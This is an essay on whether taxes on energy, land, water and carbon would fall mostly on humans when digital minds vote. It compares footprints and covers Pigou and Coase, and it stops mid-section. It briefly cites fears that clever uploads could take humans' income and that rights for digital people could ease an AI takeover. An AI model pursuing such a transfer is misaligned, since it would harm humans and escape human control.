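# Taxes on the energy, land, water and carbon that human bodies need, in a society shared with digital minds

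## What would these taxes be, and why might they fall hardest on humans?

Governments can tax energy, land, water and carbon emissions by quantity, at a set rate per kilowatt-hour, hectare, cubic metre or tonne. Everyone faces the same rate, so whoever needs more pays more. Humans differ only modestly in what they need to survive, since every human body requires food, shelter, water and warmth. The differences could be far larger in a society that humans share with digital minds, which run on computers. A digital mind needs electricity, cooling and space for its hardware, but no farmland or heated home.

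Suppose humans and digital minds live in a city that taxes energy at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. A human resident pays the tax on heating, cooking and travel, and again in the price of food, since farms, fertiliser plants and refrigerated lorries all use energy. A digital resident pays it on a processor and cooling equipment. If the human needs a hundred times as much energy to live, the human pays a hundred times as much tax, even though the law treats them identically. If the digital residents outnumber the humans, can vote and share in the revenue, they might favour a higher rate. They would also have a respectable reason for it, since energy use often does real environmental harm. The central questions are whether such taxes could transfer much of what humans own to digital minds, and whether the environmental reason would make the transfer legitimate or only make it look legitimate.

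### The terms

An emulation is a digital mind made by copying the structure of a particular human brain into software. Other digital minds would be AI systems that engineers built or trained without copying anyone. Writers define digital minds differently. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) counts only computer systems capable of subjective experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts AI systems that display enough outward traits of a mind, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they feel anything. Which definition is right matters a great deal for who has a claim on the tax revenue, though it doesn't change the size of the electricity bill.

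A mind's footprint is the energy, land or water needed to keep it going for a year, or the greenhouse gases emitted in doing so. The figure means little without a boundary on what is counted. A human's footprint is small if it includes only the calories in food, and many times larger if it includes the farm, the house and the commute. A digital mind's footprint can include the chip alone, or also the cooling plant and a share of the factory that made the chip.

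A per-unit tax is a fixed amount on each unit that someone uses or emits, whereas an income tax or a sales tax takes a percentage of a sum of money. A billionaire and a pensioner who heat identical flats to the same temperature pay the same per-unit tax on the heat.

An external cost is harm that a person's use of something does to others and that its price leaves out, such as the illness that smoke from a coal plant causes downwind. A corrective tax is a per-unit tax equal to the external cost of one more unit. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who developed the idea in the 1920s. If a kilowatt-hour does four cents of harm, the corrective tax on it is four cents. If a city charges ten cents, we can call the extra six cents the rate above damage. Correcting the harm doesn't justify this extra charge, but the city may have other reasons for it, such as paying for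 its police.

### Three measures of burden

Saying that a tax "falls hardest" on a group can mean that the group pays the largest share of all the tax, the most tax per mind, or the most tax as a share of income. People easily confuse these claims.

Suppose the city has 1,000 humans and 500,000 digital minds, and each human uses 120 times as much energy as a digital mind. The ratio comes from a hypothetical in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. It is an assumption both there and here, not a measurement. The other figures are arbitrary, except for the digital income, and the example assumes that nobody changes their energy use in response to the tax.

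| | Humans | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Energy per mind per year | 12,000 kWh | 100 kWh |
| Tax per mind, at $0.10 per kWh | $1,200 | $10 |
| Tax from the whole group | $1.2 million | $5 million |
| Share of all tax | 19% | 81% |
| Income per mind | $60,000 | $40 |
| Tax as a share of income | 2% | 25% |

A digital politician could truthfully complain that digital minds pay four-fifths of the tax, and a human politician could truthfully reply that each human pays 120 times as much as each digital mind. That second figure is the ratio of a human's footprint to a digital mind's, so it doesn't depend on the tax rate or the size of either population. Each group's share of the total does depend on population. Digital minds pay more than half only if they outnumber humans by more than the footprint ratio, which is 120 to one in this city.

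Once income is considered, the example goes against the humans' complaint. The digital income of $40 is based on economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a world where competition pushes the wages of cheap emulations, or "ems", down to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting their hardware and utilities. Ems spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. If electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour before tax, a digital mind in the invented city spends $10 on energy and $10 on hardware. That leaves $20 of its income, and the tax takes half of it.

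At a rate of one dollar per kilowatt-hour, the human owes $12,000, a fifth of a comfortable income. The digital mind owes $100 but has only $40, so it cannot go on existing unless its wages rise or the city gives money back. A digital majority would therefore not necessarily want high energy taxes. Its interest in them depends on where the revenue goes and on the incidence of the tax, meaning who bears it once prices, wages and asset values have adjusted, whereas the table shows only who hands over the money.

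Different incomes would reverse this result. If each digital mind earned $5,000, the original ten-cent tax would take 0.2% of its income, compared with 2% of the human's. A human living on $6,000 would lose 20%. A mind with a small footprint will therefore pay little tax, but even a small tax could cause it hardship if its income is low enough. Tax per mind is more useful for estimating how much wealth could leave human hands, since it gives the sum that each human loses. Estimating who could no longer afford to live also requires knowing their incomes.

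### Where the worry comes from

In Hanson's book, humans can no longer earn wages because emulations, or ems, do nearly every job better and more cheaply. Humans do not start out poor, though, because they owned everything from which the new economy grew. Hanson suggests that as a group they could keep substantial wealth in real estate, stocks, bonds and patents, much as retirees do now. Their share of the world's wealth falls while the total they own rises fast. In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he adds that ems gather in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. This puts humans in a politically awkward position, as a wealthy minority without jobs, spread over most of the land. A tax per hectare would fall on them far more than on ems.

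Hanson does expect money to move from humans to ems overall if redistribution systems simply include humans. In his blog post *Em Redistribution*, written as he was finishing the book, he reasons that a typical em is, in purely financial terms, poorer than the poorest human. Such systems might allow for how little an em needs to subsist, but he notes that they might then also encourage or even require humans who want aid to become ems, to save money. These effects all come from redistributing by income. A tax on footprints would add a similar pressure by making it more expensive to have a body.

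Shulman and Bostrom argue mainly that digital minds could turn a given quantity of resources into far more welfare than humans can, and so might have stronger claims to those resources. They also consider a universal basic income, which taxes would fund. If fast-copying digital minds had an equal right to it, an equal stipend would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. And if digital minds became an enormous supermajority, democratic principles would entitle them to control transfer payments and the system of property rights.

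The argument about footprint taxes is an inference from the work of Hanson and of Shulman and Bostrom. It combines Hanson's property-owning humans with Shulman and Bostrom's cheap, numerous digital voters, and adds a tax on energy, land, water or carbon. Shulman and Bostrom never discuss such a tax, and Hanson's chapter-by-chapter summary of *The Age of Em* doesn't mention one. A critic of Hanson's book had already raised the underlying fear in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*. The critic finds the comfortable human retirement too optimistic and expects that very clever uploads would figure out some way to take all the humans' income.

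A per-unit tax on what human bodies need is a plausible way to strip rich humans of their wealth, because it can separate humans from digital minds without naming either. An income or wealth tax heavy enough to do this would also strip rich digital minds, who would presumably resist it. The per-unit tax would leave most of the digital minds' wealth alone.

A government might also turn to new tax bases simply to raise revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that as income shifts from labour to capital, the most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero. Consumption taxes then become the main way to raise revenue and redistribute it. A constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on labour income combined with a tax on the capital people already hold, so it taxes existing wealth when the owners spend it. Hanson's scenario differs, since he expects wages to make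 up a growing fraction of income. But those wages would go to ems with little to spare, so a government might still look elsewhere for revenue.

Like an ordinary consumption tax, a footprint tax falls on existing wealth when it is spent, but it is based on physical quantities rather than prices. A rich human can lower either tax by living frugally, for example by giving up a second house and flights, but they cannot cut their footprint below what their body needs to stay healthy.

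### What the scenario assumes

Humans would pay more tax per mind than digital minds as long as a digital mind's footprint was much smaller than a human's. But a digital majority could set the rates only if digital minds existed in large numbers and the law counted them as persons or voters.

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. The median respondent gave digital minds a 20% chance of existing by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Assuming the first one was a machine-learning system created no later than 2040, the median estimate was that digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already thought the subject important. Shiller, who calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now, thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early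 2030s and billions by 2050, though the estimates are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The plausible range runs from millions to tens of billions.

Even the top of that range falls far short of the invented city's 500 to one, but digital minds could still outvote humans on a tax that humans mostly pay. Suppose that eight billion humans shared the world with forty billion digital minds, at the same footprint ratio of 120. The digital minds would have five votes in six and would pay 4% of the tax. The same problem arises whenever digital minds outnumber humans, but by less than the footprint ratio.

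A digital mind's footprint may not stay small, because digital minds can run at different speeds. In Hanson's scenario, the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, and the typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. At that speed, a digital mind in the invented city would use 100,000 kilowatt-hours in a calendar year, more than eight times the human's consumption, and owe $10,000 in tax. It would still pay only $10 for each year of life it experiences. Hanson expects ems to use much less energy than human brains do at the same speed, provided they run on reversible hardware, circuits that recover most of the energy other chips shed as heat. Whether that saving would outweigh a thousandfold speed-up depends on the engineering.

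It is also unclear what counts as one mind. Shiller points out that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and chooses to count the friends. A legislature that counted the same way would assign each friend a hundredth of the cluster's footprint and, if minds could vote, give the cluster a hundred votes instead of one, even though the hardware would be the same.

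The most doubtful assumption is that digital minds would vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that digital people will by default have no legally protected rights. It says there is a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue for damages, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected public support for full civil rights to remain limited in the decade after the first digital mind. A digital mind that cannot own anything would not pay tax itself. The server's owner would pay the tax as part of the electricity bill, and in the early years that owner would most likely be a company with human shareholders.

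## How much energy, land, water and carbon does a human mind need compared with a digital one?

The invented city's energy ratio was 120 to one, but nobody can yet measure the real ratio because nobody knows how much computation a digital mind would need. The data on human energy use are better, though estimates vary more than a hundredfold depending on how much of a person's life they include.

### What a human uses

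A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the whole body uses. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in 8.4 million joules, which averages 97 watts, or roughly 100.

Producing and cooking food takes several times more energy than the food contains. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has estimated that the food system, from fertiliser plants to kitchens, uses about 30% of the world's energy, or very roughly 700 watts per person. The world uses about 600 billion billion joules a year for all purposes, including heating, transport and factories. That is about 2,400 watts for each of eight billion people, or 21,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

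The brain's 20 watts is the right figure for comparing the efficiency of neurons and chips. An energy tax could not apply to the brain alone, though, because nobody can feed a brain without feeding the rest of the body. The average of 2,400 watts per person is closer to what such a tax would cover, but it includes holidays and sports cars as well as food, and energy use varies widely between countries. Subsistence use, the amount a body needs to stay healthy, lies somewhere between 100 and 2,400 watts and depends on the climate and on how people farm and build.

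Food accounts for most of the land and water that people use. *City Residents Play a Pivotal Role in Managing Global Food Security* puts its share at half of the world's habitable land and 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. Habitable land covers about ten billion hectares, so food takes around 0.6 hectares per person, a little less than a football pitch. Most of that is pasture, and about 0.2 hectares is cropland. People withdraw some 4,000 cubic kilometres of water a year from rivers, lakes and aquifers, or 500 cubic metres each, of which food takes 350. Studies of "water footprints" often add the rain that crops take up, which raises the total above 1,000 cubic metres per person, but a tax on metered water would not cover that rain.

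Estimates of food's share of greenhouse gas emissions differ mainly because they include different activities. *Proposed solutions to anthropogenic climate change*, a literature review, cites 34% from the EDGAR-FOOD database, which includes land clearing, packaging, transport, shops and waste. Other estimates in the review run from 26% to 30%, and some narrower ones give only 10% to 12%. *An Equality-Based Approach to Analysing the Global Food System's Fair Share* puts food emissions in 2008 at 9.8 to 16.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 1.4 to 2.5 tonnes per person. This unit converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. All human activity now emits around 6.5 tonnes per person.

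A corrective carbon tax on breathing would be zero, because breathing adds no carbon dioxide to the atmosphere over time. A person exhales around 300 kilograms of it a year, while a chip itself emits none. But the carbon in that breath came from food, and plants had taken it out of the air, usually within the previous few years. The next crop takes up the same amount again. Burning coal, by contrast, releases carbon that had been underground for millions of years.

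The loop breaks if the plants don't grow back, for instance when a farmer clears a forest and the soil then loses its carbon. A government can tax the land clearing that causes this loss. Most direct emissions from farms are gases other than carbon dioxide. *Agriculture's Contribution to Climate Change and Role in Mitigation* reports that farming produces about half of the methane and three-quarters of the nitrous oxide that humans cause. Cattle turn some of the carbon in grass into methane, which warms the planet far more than the carbon dioxide that the grass absorbed. Feeding a body therefore has an external cost, which comes from cattle, fertiliser, cleared forests and diesel.

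### How much computation a mind needs

Estimating what a digital mind needs starts with how many arithmetic operations per second a computer must perform to do what a brain does, which nobody knows. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered several ways to estimate this number. One is to count the brain's neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) and estimate how many operations would capture what each does. Another is to take the computation that artificial systems use to approximate one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scale it up to the whole brain. A third is to calculate an upper limit from the brain's energy use, since physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information and an organ that runs on 20 watts can erase only so many bits per second.

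Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates based on counting the brain's mechanisms, and finds figures between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible. He thinks 10¹⁵, or one petaflop, is more likely than not to be enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He warns that the science is far from settled and that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low estimates.

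He asked how much computation would match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Copying a particular person's brain could take far more. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it didn't, because it reproduces the brain processes that cause the behaviour.

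Neuroscientists haven't found out which biological details an emulation needs, so estimates of the computing power it would take vary widely. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the computation at several levels of detail. A coarse model that lumps neurons into populations has about 10¹³ connections, and updating each one a hundred times a second takes 10¹⁵ operations per second. Simulating every neuron's electrical pulses takes about 10¹⁸ (one exaflop). A model of the electrical behaviour of each small segment of each neuron tracks 10¹⁶ variables and takes about 10²². Models that follow proteins take even more. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still gave the range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰.

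Existing human-scale brain simulations use far more energy than a person does, but they are no guide to the minimum a digital mind would need. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a simplified human-scale model that ran on 14,000 graphics chips. At an assumed 400 watts per chip, those would draw 5.6 megawatts, which equals the entire energy use of 2,300 average humans. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator that works at a scale of 100 trillion synapses, which also needs a supercomputer.

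### From computation to watts

The chip maker NVIDIA lists a maximum of 160 exaflops at 16-bit precision for a 100-megawatt data centre filled with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, the 2026 generation. That is 1.6 trillion operations per joule of electricity. Programs seldom reach the maximum. If a digital mind ran at half that rate on the same power, it would get 0.8 trillion operations per joule.

The low case uses the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ operations per second. At 0.8 trillion operations per joule, that takes 12.5 watts, less than a brain uses. The high case uses the roadmap's spiking network, which needs 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the same efficiency, that takes 1.25 megawatts, as much as 520 average humans use for everything. The table adds three more cases and shows how much more efficient hardware would have to become for a digital mind to match a human at each boundary.

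| Operations per second | Basis | Power on 2026 hardware | Gain needed to match all human energy use (2,400 W) | Gain needed to match the body (100 W) | Gain needed to match the brain (20 W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 12.5 W | None | None | None |
| 10¹⁵ (one petaflop) | More likely than not enough, for Carlsmith | 1,250 W | None | 12.5 times | 63 times |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's range | 125 kW | 52 times | 1,250 times | 6,250 times |
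| 10¹⁸ (one exaflop) | Spiking network | 1.25 MW | 520 times | 12,500 times | 62,500 times |
| 10²² | Electrical model of neuron segments | 12.5 GW | 5 million times | 125 million times | 625 million times |

A one-petaflop mind would occupy half of one Rubin chip. It would use as much energy as the average human uses in total if its hardware did about 0.4 trillion operations per joule, as much as the human body at 10 trillion, and as much as the brain at 50 trillion. NVIDIA's peak figures rise at lower precision, to 7 trillion operations per joule with 8-bit numbers and 14 trillion with 4-bit numbers, so a petaflop mind that could run on 4-bit arithmetic would need about 140 watts. Language models often can, but nobody knows whether an emulation could.

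The bottom row exceeds a physical limit on ordinary chips. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. To run on 20 watts, a mind that needs 10²² operations per second would have to perform 5 × 10²⁰ of them per joule. An ordinary chip could not do this even if each operation erased only one bit. The mind would need something like the reversible hardware that Hanson expects ems to use.

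The average human's 2,400 watts and the petaflop mind's 1,250 watts also measure slightly different things. Figures for world energy use mostly count the energy in unburned fuel, while a data centre's meter measures electricity. A coal plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity must burn 3,125 watts' worth of coal to run a petaflop mind, which is more than the average human's total. On solar power, the mind stays well below that total. Which of the two owes more tax could therefore depend on whether the tax is on fuel or electricity.

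Memory and the links between chips may be tighter constraints than arithmetic, and Zanichelli and colleagues identify them as the bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. The roadmap's spiking network needs 8,000 terabytes to hold the state of its synapses, and the graphics chips at the whole 100-megawatt Rubin site have 12,000 terabytes of memory. One such mind would need two-thirds of the site's hardware, which draws about 67 megawatts at full load, over fifty times what the arithmetic alone requires. If the computer read all that memory at each of the roadmap's one-millisecond time steps for this kind of model, it would have to move data ten times faster than the entire site can.

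Programmers can avoid much of this by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this event-driven method could cut the computation roughly a hundredfold or more. A hundredfold reduction would bring the power needed for the exaflop mind's arithmetic down to 12.5 kilowatts, about as much as five average humans use. But Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that spikes arrive so often in densely connected networks that the two methods run at about the same speed. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage shrinks when many neurons fire at once.

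Thousands of conversations can use one stored copy of a language model, but emulations probably can't share memory this way. Emulations of different people would each need their own synapses in memory, and even copies of the same person would develop different synapses as each learned new things.

### Carbon, water and land

The best evidence on how much carbon and water a computer's electricity use involves comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured what the company's Gemini assistant used in May 2025. The median text prompt took 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, as much as a human brain uses in 43 seconds. It also caused 0.03 grams of emissions and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water.

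The measurement covers the AI chips, the ordinary processors that support them, machines kept idle in case demand rises, and cooling and power conversion, which add 9% on average across Google's data centres. It leaves out training, outside networks and the user's own device. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the figure fell to 0.10 watt-hours. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

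The one-petaflop mind would use 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year. In 2024, the local grids supplying Google emitted 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, but Google's own figure was 94 grams because it includes credit for the clean power Google buys. Making the hardware added roughly 40 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is about 30% of the total with the credit and 11% without it. In total, a petaflop mind would emit about 1.5 tonnes a year with the credit and 4.2 tonnes without it.

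Google's data centres consume 1.15 litres of cooling water per kilowatt-hour, excluding electricity used for overheads. This is about 80% of the water they withdraw. At that rate, the petaflop mind would withdraw about 15 cubic metres a year, compared with a human's 500. Including water used at power stations and chip factories could raise the digital figure several times. Published figures for AI's water use vary enormously, depending on which uses they count. Elsworth and colleagues cite a life-cycle assessment for the French company Mistral that found 45 millilitres for a single chatbot response, over 170 times Google's per-response figure.

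A rough but reasonable estimate is that a solar farm yields ten watts per square metre of land, averaged over the year. At that rate, a petaflop mind would need 125 square metres of panels, plus a few square metres of data centre. Producing food for one human takes about 6,000 square metres.

| Per year | Average human | One-petaflop digital mind | One-exaflop digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 21,000 kWh | 11,000 kWh | 11 million kWh |
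| Emissions | 6.5 tonnes | 1.5–4.2 tonnes | 1,500–4,200 tonnes |
| Water withdrawn | 500 m³ | 15 m³ | 15,000 m³ |
| Land | 6,000 m² (food only) | 125 m² | 125,000 m² |

These digital figures assume the mind runs at human speed. At the speed of Hanson's typical em, a petaflop mind would use 1.25 megawatts. But running faster could reduce the energy used per year of life experienced. If a slow mind needs far more chips for memory than for arithmetic, a faster one would use the idle computing capacity.

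Digital minds can also avoid a tax on energy by slowing down or pausing, whereas humans must keep eating to stay alive. When electricity becomes more expensive, a digital mind could run at a tenth of human speed and cut its bill by up to nine-tenths, or stop altogether and resume when prices fall.

### What AI agents use today

A chatbot answering one question does much less than a mind that works all day. AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software, are a closer comparison. They use more energy than chatbots, partly because they reread so much text. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub's coding agent, whose median request contains 68,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 750 to 1,050 for the median chat request. The agent's system had already processed and stored about 93% of the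 tokens in its requests, which spares it most of the work of rereading them.

Several users have estimated AI agents' energy use from their own records. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, calculated the energy per token from published figures for a typical query and multiplied it by the number of tokens he had used in Anthropic's Claude Code. His estimate was about 1,300 watt-hours a day, which the programmer Hunner (2026) calculates is 3.7% of an average American's electricity use. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* gives 3,000 watt-hours for another user's average day, with a range of 1,200 to 5,900 depending on the energy needed to reread stored text.

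*TokWatt* (2026), an open database of such figures, gives 2,150 watt-hours for a developer's day of using coding agents. This isn't an independent estimate, because the database bases it on the other two, and it is exactly halfway between 1,300 and 3,000. All three figures come from multiplying tokens by an assumed energy per token, rather than from metered electricity use at the data centre.

Spread over 24 hours, 2,150 watt-hours comes to about 90 watts, close to what the developer's own body uses. This doesn't mean that a digital mind needs 90 watts, because the agents sit idle for part of the day, several may run at once, and it isn't obvious that any of them is a mind or how many minds they would make. But heavy use of the most capable software agents now takes about as much energy as a body gets from food, and far less than an average human's total energy use.

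### Comparing a task with a life

*The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) compares the emissions of humans and AI per task. It spreads a person's annual emissions evenly over every hour of the year, then counts the hours the task takes. An American emits about 15 tonnes a year, or 1,700 grams an hour. At 300 words an hour, a 250-word page takes about 50 minutes and accounts for 1,400 grams. For someone in India, who emits 1.9 tonnes a year, the same page accounts for 180 grams.

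For AI, they estimated 2.2 grams per page for ChatGPT and 1.6 for BLOOM, an open language model. Most of ChatGPT's figure is a share of the emissions from training. They assumed that its maker retrained the model every month and that it answered ten million queries a day. They concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a human for each page, and 310 to 2,900 times less for each illustration, assuming an illustration takes a professional 3.2 hours.

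People go on living when AI does the task, so nearly all of the writer's 1,400 grams are still emitted if ChatGPT writes the page. That figure covers 50 minutes of heating, food, driving and everything else in an American life. The saving comes from the writer's laptop, which Tomlinson and colleagues put at 27 grams. That is still twelve times as much as ChatGPT emits, but far less than a thousand times as much. Even those 27 grams are saved only if the writer doesn't use the laptop for something else, and Tomlinson and colleagues note that the freed time may have environmental costs of its own.

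A person's whole footprint is a sensible figure for a tax on keeping a mind going, because the person has to pay the tax. The digital figure should then cover the same span of time. By Tomlinson and colleagues' numbers, ChatGPT takes 3.8 seconds to write a page, so in an hour of continuous writing it would produce about 950 pages and emit 2.1 kilograms of CO2e, slightly more than an American does in an hour. Training accounts for five-sixths of that, and its contribution per page would shrink if the same model answered more queries. The huge ratio between human and AI emissions per page comes almost entirely from AI's speed. An employer can use that ratio to see which worker emits less for a given job, but it is of very little use to a legislature working out which mind would pay more tax.

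The advantage doesn't hold for every task. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites its author's earlier finding that language models probably emit about ten times as much carbon dioxide as manual software development for comparable work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used an even wider boundary for humans. Asked about the energy that AI training uses, at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, he replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He mentioned twenty years of life and food, and the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived.

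The first part of his claim is easy to check. Over twenty years, a person who eats 100 watts' worth of food takes in 17.5 megawatt-hours, while total energy use at the world average of 2,400 watts per person comes to about 420 megawatt-hours. Tomlinson and colleagues cite 433 megawatt-hours for training BLOOM and 1,287 for GPT-3, the model on which ChatGPT was first based. Training BLOOM therefore took about as much energy as raising one average person, and training GPT-3 took about as much as raising three. Newer models need much more. A training run that used the full power of a 100-megawatt site for three months would use as much energy as raising 510 people.

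Copying changes the result in Altman's favour, because an upbringing produces one adult, while a company can run as many copies of a trained model as it has chips for. If the energy used in that three-month training run is divided among a million copies, each copy's share is 216 kilowatt-hours, which a petaflop mind would use in about a week.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates. Gizmodo granted that people and their civilisation have used a great deal of energy and water, but scorned comparing a young industry with the whole of human civilisation, and described a cold response online. Counting evolution doesn't help Altman's case either, because AI models learned from text that those same generations of humans wrote, so any human history counted towards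 a person's energy use should also be counted towards AI's. Nor does building a model save the energy of an upbringing, since parents don't raise children to get questions answered.

### Where the balance tips

Today's AI systems already emit less than humans for some quick tasks, such as drafting a page, even when the only human emissions counted are from the laptop that the person would switch off. For whole minds, the comparison depends mostly on how much computation a mind needs. On 2026 hardware, a digital mind uses less energy than the average human if it needs fewer than about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, withdraws less water below about 3 × 10¹⁶, and takes up less land below about 5 × 10¹⁶. Carlsmith's preferred estimate of the computation needed is below all three thresholds, but a detailed emulation needs far more than any of them.

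Better hardware could reverse the remaining comparisons. A petaflop mind needs a 12.5-fold gain in energy efficiency to match the human body, and 4-bit arithmetic would already provide most of that. Matching the brain alone takes a 63-fold gain. Emulations start further behind and are also harder to improve. Google cut the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold in a year, mainly by improving the models themselves, but engineers have less freedom to simplify an emulation because it has to preserve the workings of a particular brain.

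Of the four quantities, carbon depends most on where the accounting boundary is drawn. A digital mind running at one petaflop emits less than the average Indian in Tomlinson and colleagues' figures if its electricity is counted as the clean power Google buys, but more than twice as much if it is counted at the grid average.

The invented city's ratio of 120 happens to equal the average human's 2,400 watts divided by the brain's 20. It would hold if digital minds were as efficient as brains and humans paid for everything they use. Compared with a petaflop mind on current hardware, a human needs about twice as much energy, 35 times as much water and 50 times as much land. At those ratios, a digital majority that wanted a tax paid mostly by humans would do much better to tax farmland or irrigation water than electricity.

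## When does economic efficiency justify taxing energy, land, water or carbon?

A majority that wanted to tax farmland or irrigation water could argue on economic grounds that the tax might stop activities that do more harm to others than good, or that it might raise money with less waste than other taxes. A government that gives the first reason but acts on the second can set the tax far higher than the harm justifies.

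### Pigou's tax

In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou listed the costs that factory smoke imposes on a town, such as damage to buildings and vegetables, and extra laundry and artificial lighting. He thought the state could use taxes to discourage activities that impose such costs, and subsidies to encourage activities that benefit people who don't pay for them.

To see how the tax works, suppose a household heats its home with coal at a private cost of $100 a tonne. The smoke from each tonne does $60 of harm to the neighbours, so the full cost is $160 a tonne. The household needs the first tonne to avoid freezing, and each further tonne adds less comfort than the one before.

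| Tonne | Worth to the household | Full cost | Gain or loss to everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000 | $160 | +$840 |
| Second | $190 | $160 | +$30 |
| Third | $170 | $160 | +$10 |
| Fourth | $150 | $160 | −$10 |
| Fifth | $120 | $160 | −$40 |
| Sixth | $90 | $160 | −$70 |

A household that pays only the private cost of $100 a tonne burns five tonnes, because the sixth is worth less than that to it. The fourth and fifth tonnes leave everyone together $50 worse off. A tax of $60 a tonne raises the price to $160, and the household stops at three. It pays $180 in tax, but that money only changes hands. The efficiency gain is the $50 loss that the tax prevents.

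A tax above the damage of $60 a tonne also causes waste. At $100 a tonne, the household burns only one tonne and gives up two that were worth more than their full cost, a total loss of $40. The extra $40 of tax per tonne therefore makes the outcome worse by the same standard that justified the first $60.

The first tonne is subsistence use. The household would buy it at any tax below $900, so taxing it moves money without reducing smoke. The tax corrects for the smoke's harm as long as the household faces the right price for the last tonne it might burn. A government could charge $60 on every tonne and refund each household a fixed sum, and smoke would fall by about as much as without the refund. Pigou's reasoning therefore determines the tax rate but not who should get the revenue.

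### Coase's reply

In the household example, the tax treats the smoke as something the household does to its neighbours. Coase (1960) objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* that harm is reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours harms the household. The efficient outcome depends on which harm is larger and who can avoid it more cheaply.

Coase also argued that bargaining could replace the tax. In his example, a rancher's third steer tramples $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops each year. If the law makes the rancher liable, keeping the steer costs $3 in damages. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the steer gone, so keeping it means turning down as much as $3. Either way, the rancher keeps the steer only if it brings in at least $3 more than its other costs. Liability therefore affects how much money each neighbour ends up with, but not the size of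 the herd.

Private bargaining works only if the law clearly defines who has the right and bargaining costs little. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, adds that both sides must have the same information about the deal. Two neighbours can often meet these conditions, but millions of people living under the same smoke cannot, because each would have to find the others, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone kept to it. Coase accepted that such costs prevent many bargains, and that direct government regulation might then work better.

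Even where bargaining fails, a tax equal to the damage can be wasteful. Coase imagined a factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year. A device that stops the smoke costs $90 a year, while the residents could avoid the damage by moving away, at a cost of $40. A $100 tax makes the factory install the device, which wastes $50 compared with the residents moving. Coase suggested that the residents would need to be taxed too, to make them consider the cost their presence imposes on the factory.

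This objection would be stronger in a society with digital minds. Suppose dust from ploughed fields clogs the cooling system of a data centre. The digital minds inside could perhaps move to another site overnight, but the farm has to stay where it is. If a million digital minds copied themselves into the data centre, the dust would harm more victims, so the corrective tax on it would rise even though the farm had changed nothing. Coase warned that such a tax on a factory's smoke could lead to too little smoke and too many people living nearby, and digital minds could multiply much faster than those residents.

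### Higher prices are not external costs

People also affect each other by competing for the same things. If a human family buys a hectare of farmland, a company that wanted to put solar panels there has to look elsewhere and may pay more. That effect on the company, and on the digital minds who needed the power, does not by itself justify a corrective tax.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the price of the hectare already includes what the other bidders would have paid. If new demand pushes the price of electricity from ten cents to eleven per kilowatt-hour, someone who buys 1,000 kilowatt-hours pays $10 more, and the seller receives $10 more. But nobody receives the $60 that the neighbours lose to smoke.

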